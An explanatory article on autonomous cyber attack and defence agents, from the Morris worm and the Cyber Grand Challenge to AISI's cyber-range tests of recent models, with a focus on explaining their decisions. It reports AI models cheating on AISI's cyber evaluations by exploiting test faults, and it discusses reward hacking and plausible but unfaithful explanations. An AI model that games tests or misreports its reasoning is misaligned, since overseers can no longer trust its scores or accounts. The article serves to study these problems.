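# Autonomous cyber attack and defence systems, and how their decisions can be explained

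## What makes a cyber system autonomous, and what counts as explaining its decisions?

An autonomous cyber system is software that observes a computer network or program, chooses actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. Some systems attack by searching for weaknesses and breaking in, whether for a criminal or for an owner testing the defences. Others defend by detecting intruders, limiting the damage and repairing it. Many now rely on machine learning, so the reasons for an action may lie in thousands or billions of numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that give people a usable account of why an AI system produced an output or took an action.

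Suppose a hospital's defensive system disconnects a server from the network at 2:50 a.m. Doctors can no longer open the laboratory results stored on it, and the laboratory starts phoning urgent results to the wards. One analyst is on duty in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's networks, assesses alerts and responds to intrusions. She is the operator, the person responsible for supervising the system while it runs. Her screen shows an alert (an automatic notice of possibly malicious activity) and one line of text: "Bulk renaming of files, server isolated."

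That line has two possible explanations. An intruder may have found a vulnerability (a flaw in software or in its settings), used an exploit (code or a technique that takes advantage of the flaw) and begun encrypting the hospital's files for ransom. Isolating the server is then sound containment, which limits an intrusion, and reconnecting it would let the damage spread. Or the IT department may be moving the laboratory's files to new storage, as it had planned for weeks, and nobody gave the defensive system that information. In that case, the isolation causes the only harm that night. The analyst has to decide whether to reverse the isolation with only that one line as evidence. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) describes a very similar hypothetical scenario, in which a defensive agent mistakes an approved bulk migration for ransomware and disrupts a service that customers use.

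### Automation and autonomy

A far simpler, automated system could have isolated the same server by following a rule written by the IT staff, such as disconnecting any machine that renames more than 500 files in a minute. *CAI Fluency* (2025) distinguishes automation, the execution of predefined tasks, from autonomy, which requires adaptive behaviour. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) emphasises independent decision-making in changing and unpredictable surroundings. The fixed rule needs little explanation, because the analyst can read the threshold, see that 2,300 files were renamed, and know why the rule fired. An autonomous system could have watched for longer, suspended one account or blocked a single connection instead, so the analyst also needs to know why it chose isolation over a milder action.

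In practice, the same software can be autonomous at one moment and merely automatic at the next. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, describes a defensive agent that grew out of a NATO research project and calls it "a doer, not merely a watcher". He grants that existing tools also act, by quarantining files and stopping suspicious connections, but they mostly lack the ability to weigh options and carry out a response of several steps. However, his own agent falls back on fixed condition-action rules when there is no time to deliberate.

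CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, offers a working definition in a joint report with the Alan Turing Institute, which describes autonomous defence systems as ones that put together and carry out "safe, proportionate and effective courses of action" without direct human tasking. This definition makes good decisions part of autonomy, but a system that wrongly isolates a laboratory server is still autonomous.

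### How far a person is involved

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out five levels of autonomy for security work. At the lowest, a person does everything; at the next, the machine only advises. The remaining three are the ones that people usually argue about:

| Arrangement | What happens | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person approves each action before the system carries it out | The analyst clicks "isolate", or does not |
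| Human on the loop | The system acts within limits that someone set in advance; a person can veto or halt it | The server is already off, and the analyst may restore it |
| Human out of the loop | The system acts; people learn of it afterwards or not at all | The analyst finds the isolation in a morning summary |

The hospital analyst is on the loop because, as CSET points out, an agent that waits for approval at every step loses its main advantage over human defenders, which is speed. Ghanem would let a system isolate a working server under this arrangement only if automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it. Otherwise, a person should approve the isolation first.

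*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) defines human control as *H* = 1 − *A*, where *A* is the level of autonomy and both range from 0 to 1. This is a useful simplification, but it suggests that a system has only one level of autonomy. A hospital might let the same system sort alerts unattended, block outside addresses under supervision, and disable a doctor's account only with approval. The power to veto an action also means little unless someone can use it. An analyst who first learns of a network isolation forty minutes later, when a ward complains, was not on the loop in any useful sense. Kang and colleagues propose estimating the probability that a qualified person could override an action within a set time.

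*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) compared 47 offensive and 35 defensive systems built on language models, and found that most of the offensive ones run without human approval, while the defensive ones tend to keep a human checkpoint. This is probably partly because offensive agents often work in sealed test environments, where a mistake harms nobody.

### Observing, deciding, acting

Attacking and defending systems both repeat a basic cycle of observing, deciding and acting. Kott divides a defensive agent's work into sensing its surroundings, planning and selecting an action, executing it, learning from the result, and exchanging information with other agents. In the hospital, the system collects records of file activity, logins and connections, and uses them to estimate what is happening. It then compares the available responses, sends a command that disconnects the server, and checks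 that the command took effect.

Each action changes what the system observes next, which makes it hard to judge whether the action succeeded. If a defence system takes a server off the network, the server's suspicious connections stop whether or not there was an intruder, so their stopping is not evidence that the isolation was right.

The cycle also helps locate a mistake. In Kang and colleagues' scenario, the mistake occurs before the agent weighs its responses, because nobody had entered the migration window into the limits on the agent's actions. An explanation of only why the agent chose isolation over other responses would miss this.

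Intruders, human or machine, go through a sequence of their own. Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, use six stages:

- Reconnaissance: the attacker gathers information about the target.
- Initial compromise: the attacker gains a first foothold, for instance with a stolen password.
- Privilege escalation: the attacker obtains wider rights than the first foothold gave.
- Lateral movement: the attacker spreads from one machine to others on the same network.
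- Command and control: the attacker keeps a channel open for directing the compromised machines.
- Data exfiltration: the attacker copies data out.

Real intrusions skip stages and return to earlier ones, and a ransom attack may end in encryption as well as theft. The stage affects the analyst's choice because isolating a machine during lateral movement can save the rest of the network, whereas isolating it after the attacker has taken the data saves much less.

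### Two families of agent

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its designers usually place it in a simulated network, where a reward function assigns a score to the result of each action, such as a positive score for a clean machine or a negative one for an interrupted service. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule (often a neural network) it uses to choose an action based on what it observes, so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. What the agent learns therefore depends on how the reward is defined. CSET warns that an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off all systems may achieve it by turning them all off.

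Such an agent leaves behind mostly numbers for inspection. In a worked example by Phan and colleagues, one part of a learned defence system estimates the stage of the intrusion, giving a probability of 0.78 to lateral movement and 0.03 to no attack. The policy takes this estimate into account and then isolates the machine. The hospital analyst could easily read a figure like 0.78, but she could not tell from it which events had raised it or why the policy chose isolation over a milder response.

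A language-model agent is a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to generate text, connected to tools and memory so that it plans and acts in a loop towards a goal. The surrounding software gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a search of the server's logs or a command that disables an account. The model generates a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool and returns the result, and the loop continues. This leaves a transcript of the tool calls, their results and often a reasoning trace, which is the text the model writes while working towards an action. In the hospital example, the transcript might contain a log search, a statement that the pattern resembles ransomware, and the command that isolated the server.

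This is much easier to read than a row of probabilities, but it can mislead. The tool calls record what happened, while the sentences between them are text the model generated, which may not reflect what led to the next call. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training on human feedback may push models towards explanations that are more convincing to people but less accurate.

### What counts as an explanation

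Definitions of an explanation vary in how much they require. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) define an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. At this first step they deliberately don't require it to be correct or even intelligible, so the single line on the analyst's screen would qualify. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses a stricter definition from a survey by Tim Miller, in which an explanation is "an assignment of causal responsibility". Miller also stresses that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. The analyst needs the stricter kind, because she wants to know what made the system isolate the server rather than suspend an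 account.

There are two broad ways to explain a system's decisions. One is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow directly. An example is a short decision tree that isolates a server if files are changing in bulk, no maintenance is scheduled and the account is unfamiliar. The other is a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after the decision by a method separate from the model that made it. A common example is Shapley values, which divide responsibility for an output among the inputs. Most learned policies need post-hoc explanations. CSET counted 20,938 adjustable numbers in the agent that won one public contest for defensive agents, which is tiny for a neural network but still far too many for a person to read.

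Post-hoc methods explain an action only after it has been taken, such as shutting down a server, and this delay matters more in cyber defence than in most fields. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that such explanations do not influence whether an action goes ahead, and proposes building explanation into the decision process itself. That may well help, but a claim that a system is "interpretable by design" still needs to be checked. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, cite attention, a component of language models that researchers treated as showing how the models reason until later studies cast doubt on it.

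### Plausible but unfaithful

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision.

The one line on the analyst's screen gives bulk renaming as the reason for isolating the machine. She checks and finds that 2,300 files have been renamed, as happens in a ransomware attack. The explanation is plausible and every fact in it is true, but the policy might have responded to a maintenance account logging in at night and not to the renaming at all. If only intruders used such accounts after midnight in the simulated network where the agent trained, the policy could have learned to isolate any machine where one appeared.

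The analyst learns about the migration from the IT department and restores the server. The next day, her colleagues adjust the system to tolerate bulk renaming during planned work. A week later, an engineer logs in at 1 a.m. to install a routine update. The update renames no files, but the system still cuts off another server. The more serious problem is that the hospital now believes it is protected against bulk encryption, when the system is actually responding to night-time maintenance.

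Reading an explanation more carefully does not reveal whether it is faithful to the model, according to Jacovi and Goldberg, because people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not have needed one. The test has to involve the model. If an explanation says that a policy isolated a server because of renaming events, a developer can replay the same data without those events and see whether the policy still isolates the server. If it does, renaming was not the decisive cause. Passing such a test proves less than failing it. Because any explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that perfect faithfulness will not be achieved, and they call for judging it by degree instead. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest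 on different assumptions and can disagree.

An explanation can be wrong even when the decision is correct, and Phillips and colleagues distinguish decision accuracy from explanation accuracy. In the hospital example, if a real intruder had been using the maintenance account, isolation would have been right, but the line about renaming would have been just as unfaithful.

Some work on cyber defence uses "faithful" more loosely. Phan and colleagues call an incident report faithful to the extent that its claims match the evidence given to the language model that wrote it. The share of unsupported claims fell from 32% with plain prompting to 8% with structured evidence and an automatic check. These figures come from the team's own test network and a model released in 2023, so the exact rates may differ elsewhere. The measure also doesn't check the output of an earlier explanation module, so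 if that module names the wrong cause, the report can repeat the error and still get a perfect score.

### Who is asking

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that anyone who calls a system interpretable should say for whom. They distinguish six roles around a machine-learning system, including the people its decisions affect (here, patients and ward staff). For autonomous cyber systems, three audiences matter most, and they work on very different timescales.

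The operator has seconds or minutes. Analysts may face hundreds or thousands of alerts, so *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026) values explanations that shorten the time needed to confirm an alert. At ten to three, the analyst can use one or two reasons she can check, an honest indication of uncertainty, and information about which services depend on the server and whether she can safely undo its isolation, but a complete account of the neural network would be useless to her.

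A developer has days, and cares less about a single server than about the policy's general behaviour, such as whether it isolates every machine where a maintenance account appears. Answering that takes many cases, access to the model's internals and the freedom to rerun the model on altered data. A developer is much better placed than an operator to find out that an explanation was unfaithful.

An investigator may have to reconstruct what happened weeks later, perhaps because a delayed laboratory result harmed a patient. For this purpose, Kang and colleagues recommend that the system record the alerts and context it received, the versions of the model and policy, the confidence scores, the actions it considered, the commands it ran and any human override, all in a store that the agent cannot rewrite. The version numbers matter because, if the supplier has since updated the model, a newly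 generated explanation would describe a different model from the one that cut off the server.

Job titles are only a rough guide to what a person needs from the system. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based schemes for conflating people's expertise with their needs, and for often treating roles as fairly static. An analyst who used to manage databases might recognise a storage migration from the file names alone, while a colleague in her first month in the same job would need the system to show her the maintenance calendar.

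## How did autonomous attack and defence develop?

Software broke into computers without human direction long before it could plan an attack. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone opening a file. The Morris worm had a handful of built-in ways into a machine, such as guessing weak passwords. It tried them one after another, and each copy that got in did the same. It infected an estimated 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time.

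Morris set the worm's rules in advance, so it broke into machines without anyone approving each break-in. Each new copy checked whether the machine already had one. Morris expected administrators to fake a "yes" as a defence, so he made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. That rate was much too high, and copies piled up until machines slowed to a halt. The worm could not detect the slowdown or change its behaviour in response. Programmers who analysed its code could explain the whole failure by the reinstallation rule.

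Later worms spread faster but were no better at planning. In January 2003, Slammer simply sent copies of itself to random addresses and infected most of the vulnerable servers within about ten minutes, faster than any human team could respond.

Defenders automated their own work with playbooks, which are fixed lists of steps for a given type of alert. A playbook for a fraudulent email might look up the sender's address, delete every copy of the message from staff mailboxes and open a case for an analyst. In the 2010s vendors began to sell security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software, which runs playbooks. A playbook can branch only where its author put a branch, so its decisions are as easy to explain as those of any fixed rule.

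### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted machines that could deal with software nobody had analysed before. In 2013 it announced the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between cyber reasoning systems, which automatically find flaws in software, prove that the flaws are real and repair them. The effort cost about $55 million over three years, according to eWeek. More than 100 teams entered. A qualifying round in June 2015 gave them 131 purpose-built programs to work on, and the best seven teams reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016.

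The final was a machine-only version of capture the flag, a hacking game in which teams attack each other's software while defending their own. The organisers cut off the teams' access to their systems before the start. Each system ran the same programs, all with hidden flaws. Some of the programs recreated notable past bugs and worms, as Dark Reading's *team with carnegie mellon roots wins machine hacking contest* describes. The systems received only the binaries, the instructions that a processor runs, and not the source code that programmers write. A system could patch its own copy of a program or submit a proof that an opponent's copy was still vulnerable. The official record, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, shows 96 rounds in a little over nine hours, or less than six minutes a round.

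The scoring determined what the machines had to weigh up. LegitBS's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set*, a guide for the teams, gives the basic formula as a product of three terms. The blogger fuzyll, in *the only winning move*, traced the full version to an event brochure, after the live broadcast had displayed two formulas that contradicted each other:

score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

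Availability measured whether a program still worked after patching and how much extra time and memory it used. Security measured how well it withstood attacks, and evaluation rewarded proofs against opponents. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's scoreboard archive, *Scores as of this round*, gives their maximum values as 1, 2 and 2 respectively, so a program could earn up to 400 points in a round. Because the three values were multiplied together, a patch that disabled a program earned nothing, even if it made the program perfectly secure. A patch that cut availability to 0.6 reduced a perfect score to 240.

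DARPA (2016) published the audited results:

| System | Team | Based in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | Pittsburgh | First, $2 million |
| Xandra | TECHx | Ithaca and Charlottesville | Second, $1 million |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | Santa Barbara | Third, $750,000 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red | Arlington, Virginia | Finalist |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | Berkeley, Syracuse and Lausanne | Finalist |
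| Jima | CSDS | Moscow, Idaho | Finalist |
| Crspy | disekt | Athens, Georgia | Finalist |

### How a cyber reasoning system worked

Mayhem combined two ways of searching for flaws. One, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it crash. Fuzzing is fast, but it gets stuck where the program requires a specific input. If part of a program runs only after the user types a certain eight-digit number, a fuzzer guessing at random has 100 million possibilities to choose from.

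Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would lead to a given part of the program. In IEEE Spectrum's *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them*, David Brumley, one of Mayhem's creators, gives the example of a program that checks whether *x* + 5 = 7. A fuzzer tries numbers until one fits, while symbolic execution solves the equation. The same method gets past the eight-digit number at once. Its weakness is path explosion (Brooks, 2017, *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques*). Every point where a program can go two ways may double the number of paths to examine, so thirty such points in a row can produce more than a billion paths.

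Mayhem ran symbolic execution and fuzzing in parallel. When symbolic execution found an input that reached a new region of the program, the fuzzer tested that region with variations of the input. Mechanical Phish also combined the two methods, but it used the more computationally demanding symbolic execution selectively to help its fuzzer.

After finding a flaw, Mayhem generated a working exploit, which proved that the flaw was real. It also produced a patch, and its designers tried to keep the extra processing to 5% or less. A patch could still lose more points than it saved, so an expert system (a program that applies rules written by specialists) decided when to install it. The expert system made this decision under uncertainty, and an observer would have needed its rules to understand the choice. The search for flaws was much easier to explain, because anyone could run the exploit and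 watch the program fail.

Mayhem built a large lead, then stopped submitting anything after round 40. The organisers refused the team's request for a restart. According to IEEE Spectrum, the team expected to lose because the scores stayed secret until the end, but the early lead was enough to win.

### Against human teams

The organisers of DEF CON, the hacker convention held alongside the final, invited Mayhem to play in their own capture-the-flag contest, which started the next day. Until then, only people had competed in it. Mike Walker, who ran DARPA's programme, said beforehand that anything but last place "would be shocking". Mayhem finished last of fifteen teams, though it had pulled ahead of human teams at several points. LegitBS (2016), the group that ran the contest, recorded 72,047 points for Mayhem, 73,368 for the team just above it and 113,555 for the winners.

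Walker claimed in DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) that the final between machines had given "clear proof of principle" for cyber defence at machine speed, and he compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight. That is fair as long as one remembers how limited the demonstration was. *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017) reports that the seven systems together exploited only 20 of the contest's programs, out of a total given as 82 in one place and 87 in another. The programs also ran on a purpose-built operating system with seven basic functions, far fewer than ordinary software uses.

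Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, whose laboratory had built Mechanical Phish, argued that autonomous systems were held back by their limited ability to work out what a program is for. A text-based game may have a flaw that appears only after several correct moves, and random input rarely gets that far. They therefore changed Mechanical Phish so that it could send programs to people without security training, who would use them and supply sensible inputs. On a set of 85 programs, the number of bugs it found rose from 36 to 56. The software still ran the analysis and decided when to request help, whereas an expert usually directs the tool.

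### NATO's design for a defender on its own

Mayhem and its rivals repaired programs, but they did not look for intruders already inside a network or choose how to respond to them. In September 2016, a month after the final, a NATO research group began to design software that would do both. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) sets out the group's reference architecture, a common plan that would let agents built by different member states work together.

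The architecture is the source of the five functions in Kott's later account. An intrusion would pass through its components roughly as follows:

1. Sensors collect data about the defended system and about the agent itself.
2. A state identifier compares the data with patterns the agent has learned. If it finds a risky one, it starts the planner.
3. The planner searches a repertoire of responses and proposes one or more plans, using a model of how each action would change the system.
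4. An action selector checks the proposals against the agent's goals and technical limits, removes what does not fit and adds precautions.
5. The agent carries out the plan, monitors whether each step ran and had the right effect, and adjusts the plan if something goes wrong.
6. A learning component uses the results to update the agent's knowledge.

Theron and colleagues illustrate the last step with an example. The agent checks a file system, finds an unexpected file and deletes it. It then observes traffic to the enemy's command-and-control system. A playbook that ended with the deletion would have missed this traffic and recorded a success.

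Military planners wanted such an agent because they expected specialists to be scarce on a battlefield and human reactions to be too slow. They also assumed that the agent would often be cut off, because some vehicles would have to keep radio silence and others would lose contact through poor bandwidth or a link they could no longer trust. Specialists could fully examine such a vehicle only after it returned to base. A security operations centre would still monitor less critical systems that stayed connected, such as office networks.

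This assumption limits the design's safeguards. Theron and colleagues want the agent to avoid harming its own side partly by calling on a human supervisor, but an isolated agent cannot reach one. It can still move elsewhere, switch to a fail-safe mode or, as a last resort, destroy itself. Nobody can veto an isolated agent's actions as they happen, so any explanation has to come from records the agent kept while it was alone. The architecture was still an untested proposal. The group planned a basic prototype by 2019 and thought an effective agent might take about ten years.

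### The 2023 forecast

Reinforcement learning offered a way to build the planner without writing all its rules by hand. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a joint report by CSET and the Alan Turing Institute, traces how slowly the method reached network security, drawing on literature reviews, 23 expert interviews and original experiments. In 2016, the year a learned system beat a world champion at Go, the Cyber Grand Challenge contained almost no machine learning. Lohn and colleagues call the competing systems "not particularly autonomous" because people had prescribed most of their techniques. That seems too strict, since the systems chose among several actions and carried them out with no human able to intervene, even if people had written the methods of choosing.

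Interest in autonomous attack and defence grew once researchers had simulated networks in which to train agents. Defence laboratories and Microsoft published such networks from 2021, and an Australian one became the basis of the CAGE challenges, a series of contests for defensive agents trained by machine learning. The agents remained rudimentary. In a real network, a defender has a practically unlimited number of possible actions and faces an intruder who conceals information, whereas a Go player has at most 361 moves at a time and can see the whole board. Agents trained in one simulated network also performed poorly when that network changed slightly.

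Lohn and colleagues found that nobody had deployed an autonomous cyber defence system operationally. They called it "a long-term ambition that can only be realised years into the future".

### The arrival of language-model agents

Less than a year later, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) described a different kind of system, this one for attack, in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They used 91 lines of code to connect GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to a web browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a tool for running code. They gave the agent public descriptions of known flaws and had it attack copies of the affected software in a sealed environment.

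GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws (87%) in a test set of only 15, where a flaw counted as exploited if any of five attempts worked. Its success rate on a single attempt was 40%. Nine weaker models exploited none. Two widely used scanning tools also exploited none, but that comparison is not very informative because several of the flaws were of a kind those tools cannot handle.

Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in a third of cases and exploited only one of the 15. It was therefore much better at exploiting known weaknesses than at finding and exploiting new ones. Known weaknesses still matter a great deal, because many organisations take weeks or months to install a patch.

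Memorised answers are unlikely to explain GPT-4's success, since it exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after its training data ended. However, the agent could search the web and may have found instructions that someone had already posted. Fang and colleagues withheld their prompt for safety reasons, so outsiders could not easily repeat the test. They also tested only open-source software whose flaws they could reproduce. They estimated that a successful exploit cost $8.80 with the agent and $25 with a human expert, assuming the expert would need half an hour at $50 an hour.

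These results describe a model from 2023, and newer models have long since surpassed it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes follow-up work in which teams of agents shared information to exploit flaws that had no public description. In attacks and cyber range tests in 2025 and 2026, agents linked several stages of an intrusion.

The same survey calls the change qualitative, arguing that older automated methods needed expertise, source code and days of computing. But in the 2016 contest, Mayhem found and exploited flaws in minutes without source code. The larger change was that people had to build much less beforehand. Mayhem's creators spent years on a system for analysing binaries, whereas a general-purpose model and a short program could attack websites, software packages and server tools. However, it became less clear how the system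 made its decisions. GPT-4 chose each step by generating text, and there is no rule or equation that would explain why it picked one line of attack over another.

Language models then changed defence as well. *SoK* (2026) describes the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, as a successor to the 2016 contest. In the newer challenge, autonomous systems find and repair flaws in open-source software. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) contrasts the rigid pipelines of 2016 with this newer work on the source code of large, real programs.

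The 2023 forecast has therefore held up only in part. It concerned agents trained by reinforcement learning that would operate across a live network and take high-impact decisions. Caution about such agents still looks reasonable, and *A Survey on Agentic Security* found that even defensive systems built on language models mostly kept a human checkpoint in 2025. In software repair, a narrower part of defence, the advance came after about two years, from a type of model outside the forecast's intended scope.

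### Timeline

| Date | Milestone | What the machine decided |
|---|---|---|
| November 1988 | The Morris worm spreads across the early internet | Where to spread next, by fixed rules |
| January 2003 | Slammer infects most vulnerable servers in about ten minutes | Almost nothing; it chose addresses at random |
| 2010s | Security teams adopt software that runs response playbooks | Which prewritten branch matched an alert |
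| June 2015 | Cyber Grand Challenge teams compete to qualify on 131 programs | Where to look for flaws and how to patch them |
| 4 August 2016 | Mayhem wins the final | Also when to install a patch and which exploits to submit |
| August 2016 | Mayhem finishes last of 15 against human teams at DEF CON | The same, against people |
| 2018 | NATO's research group publishes its architecture for a defence agent | On paper, a whole plan of response, out of contact if necessary |
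| 2021 | Simulated networks for training cyber agents become widely available; the CAGE challenges begin | Which defensive action to take, learned from rewards |
| June 2023 | CSET and the Alan Turing Institute find no autonomous defence system in operational use | – |
| April 2024 | Fang and colleagues report that GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known flaws when given descriptions | Each step of an attack on one known flaw |
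| August 2025 | Seven systems compete in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge | How to find and repair flaws in real open-source software |
| 2025–2026 | Language-model agents link several stages of an attack, in range tests and real intrusions | What to do next as an intrusion unfolds |
| February 2026 | *SoK* reports that the AI Cyber Challenge finalists' systems are becoming open source | – |

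## Which parts of an attack can machines now carry out?

In tests, language-model agents can now turn a foothold in a simulated company network into control of that network without human help. Most of these tests start after the first break-in, and nobody was monitoring the simulated networks, so there is less evidence about whether agents can break in or avoid detection. Among real attackers who use AI, many use it mainly to write malicious code, while a smaller group lets it run parts of an intrusion.

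### The parts of an attack agent

An attack agent has the model, tools and memory of any language-model agent, together with a coordinator:

- Model: it generates each request, such as one to list the machines on a network.
- Tools: many are the same programs that professional security testers use.
- Memory: the software stores what the agent has found, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.
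- Coordinator: a program, or another model, divides the job into smaller tasks, hands them to one or more agents and decides what happens when a task fails.

Suppose an agent is carrying out a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a company's network. Early on, it finds an old password in a shared folder. Three hours later, it reaches a database that requires a login. If the memory has kept the password and the coordinator returns it to the model at that point, the model can generate a request to try it. Otherwise, the agent may spend the rest of the day searching for a password it has already found.

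The coordinator can be very simple, as in Fang and colleagues' GPT-4 agent. More elaborate coordinators run several agents at once, so one can map the network while another examines a login page. People can also do part of the coordinator's job, such as choosing the targets or approving the move from one stage to the next.

Developers call everything around the model its scaffolding. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) expect scaffolding to become the main difference between the most dangerous attackers and the rest, because attackers increasingly ask models for the same techniques. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

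### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built several cyber ranges, which are isolated simulated networks for testing attackers or defenders. One, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines on four subnetworks. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to takeover of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The designers planted the weaknesses and arranged them in a chain. The attacker already has access to the network when each attempt starts.

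Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the whole chain. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit.

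Long attacks are hard partly because each step is another chance to fail. If all 32 steps were independent and equally difficult, a model that finished 3 runs in 10 would succeed at about 96.3% of steps, since 0.963³² ≈ 0.3. To finish 6 in 10, it would need to succeed at about 98.4%. Real steps vary greatly in difficulty, and an agent can often retry a failed one, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability can double the number of completed attacks.

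AISI saw such a doubling in May, when a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each time, the increase could be chance. But the newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had got stuck in the ordinary office computers that lead to the industrial part, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

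OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. It initially succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in 3 of 10 in the results AISI published in May.

The range had no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that companies normally use. It also did not penalise agents for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

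### How fast the length of tasks has grown

AISI also tracks progress by the length of task a model can complete, measured as the time a human expert would take. The tasks are short, self-contained exercises, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a single program. AISI timed experts on over a third of them and relied on estimates for the rest. From a model's success rates across the whole set, it calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

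In December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, put the doubling time at roughly eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from AISI, explains that the institute's internal estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, counting from late 2024. In a year, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and to just over an hour and a half at the faster one.

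Other measurements give similar rates. *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, published by The Decoder, reports a study that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, carried out with ten security professionals. The study found that the length of offensive cyber tasks AI models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. For software tasks more generally, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit.

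Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, and the tests could no longer measure them properly. AISI's set contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a task length. AISI does not know whether progress has sped up again or whether these two models were exceptions.

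The doubling time also depends on how AISI runs the test. Later in 2026, AISI reported that raising the limit on computing power changes how fast the best models appear to improve. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so any single score warrants caution. If a test checks only the final answer, a model can pass by exploiting a fault in the test rather than showing the skill it is meant to measure.

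### Zero Energy

By the end of 2026 AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the network had separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on its machines to block suspicious activity.

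Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no planted route, and its designers knew of no way through. The models had to recover a stored credential belonging to the research section's main administrator, which would give them control of the section's Windows machines. They started with this goal but no hints or login credentials.

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
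|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

All three are general-purpose OpenAI models, and GPT-5.6 Sol is the oldest. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row do not prove that a model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would manage this about one time in twenty. Even so, the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to put down to luck, unless AISI gave that model very few attempts.

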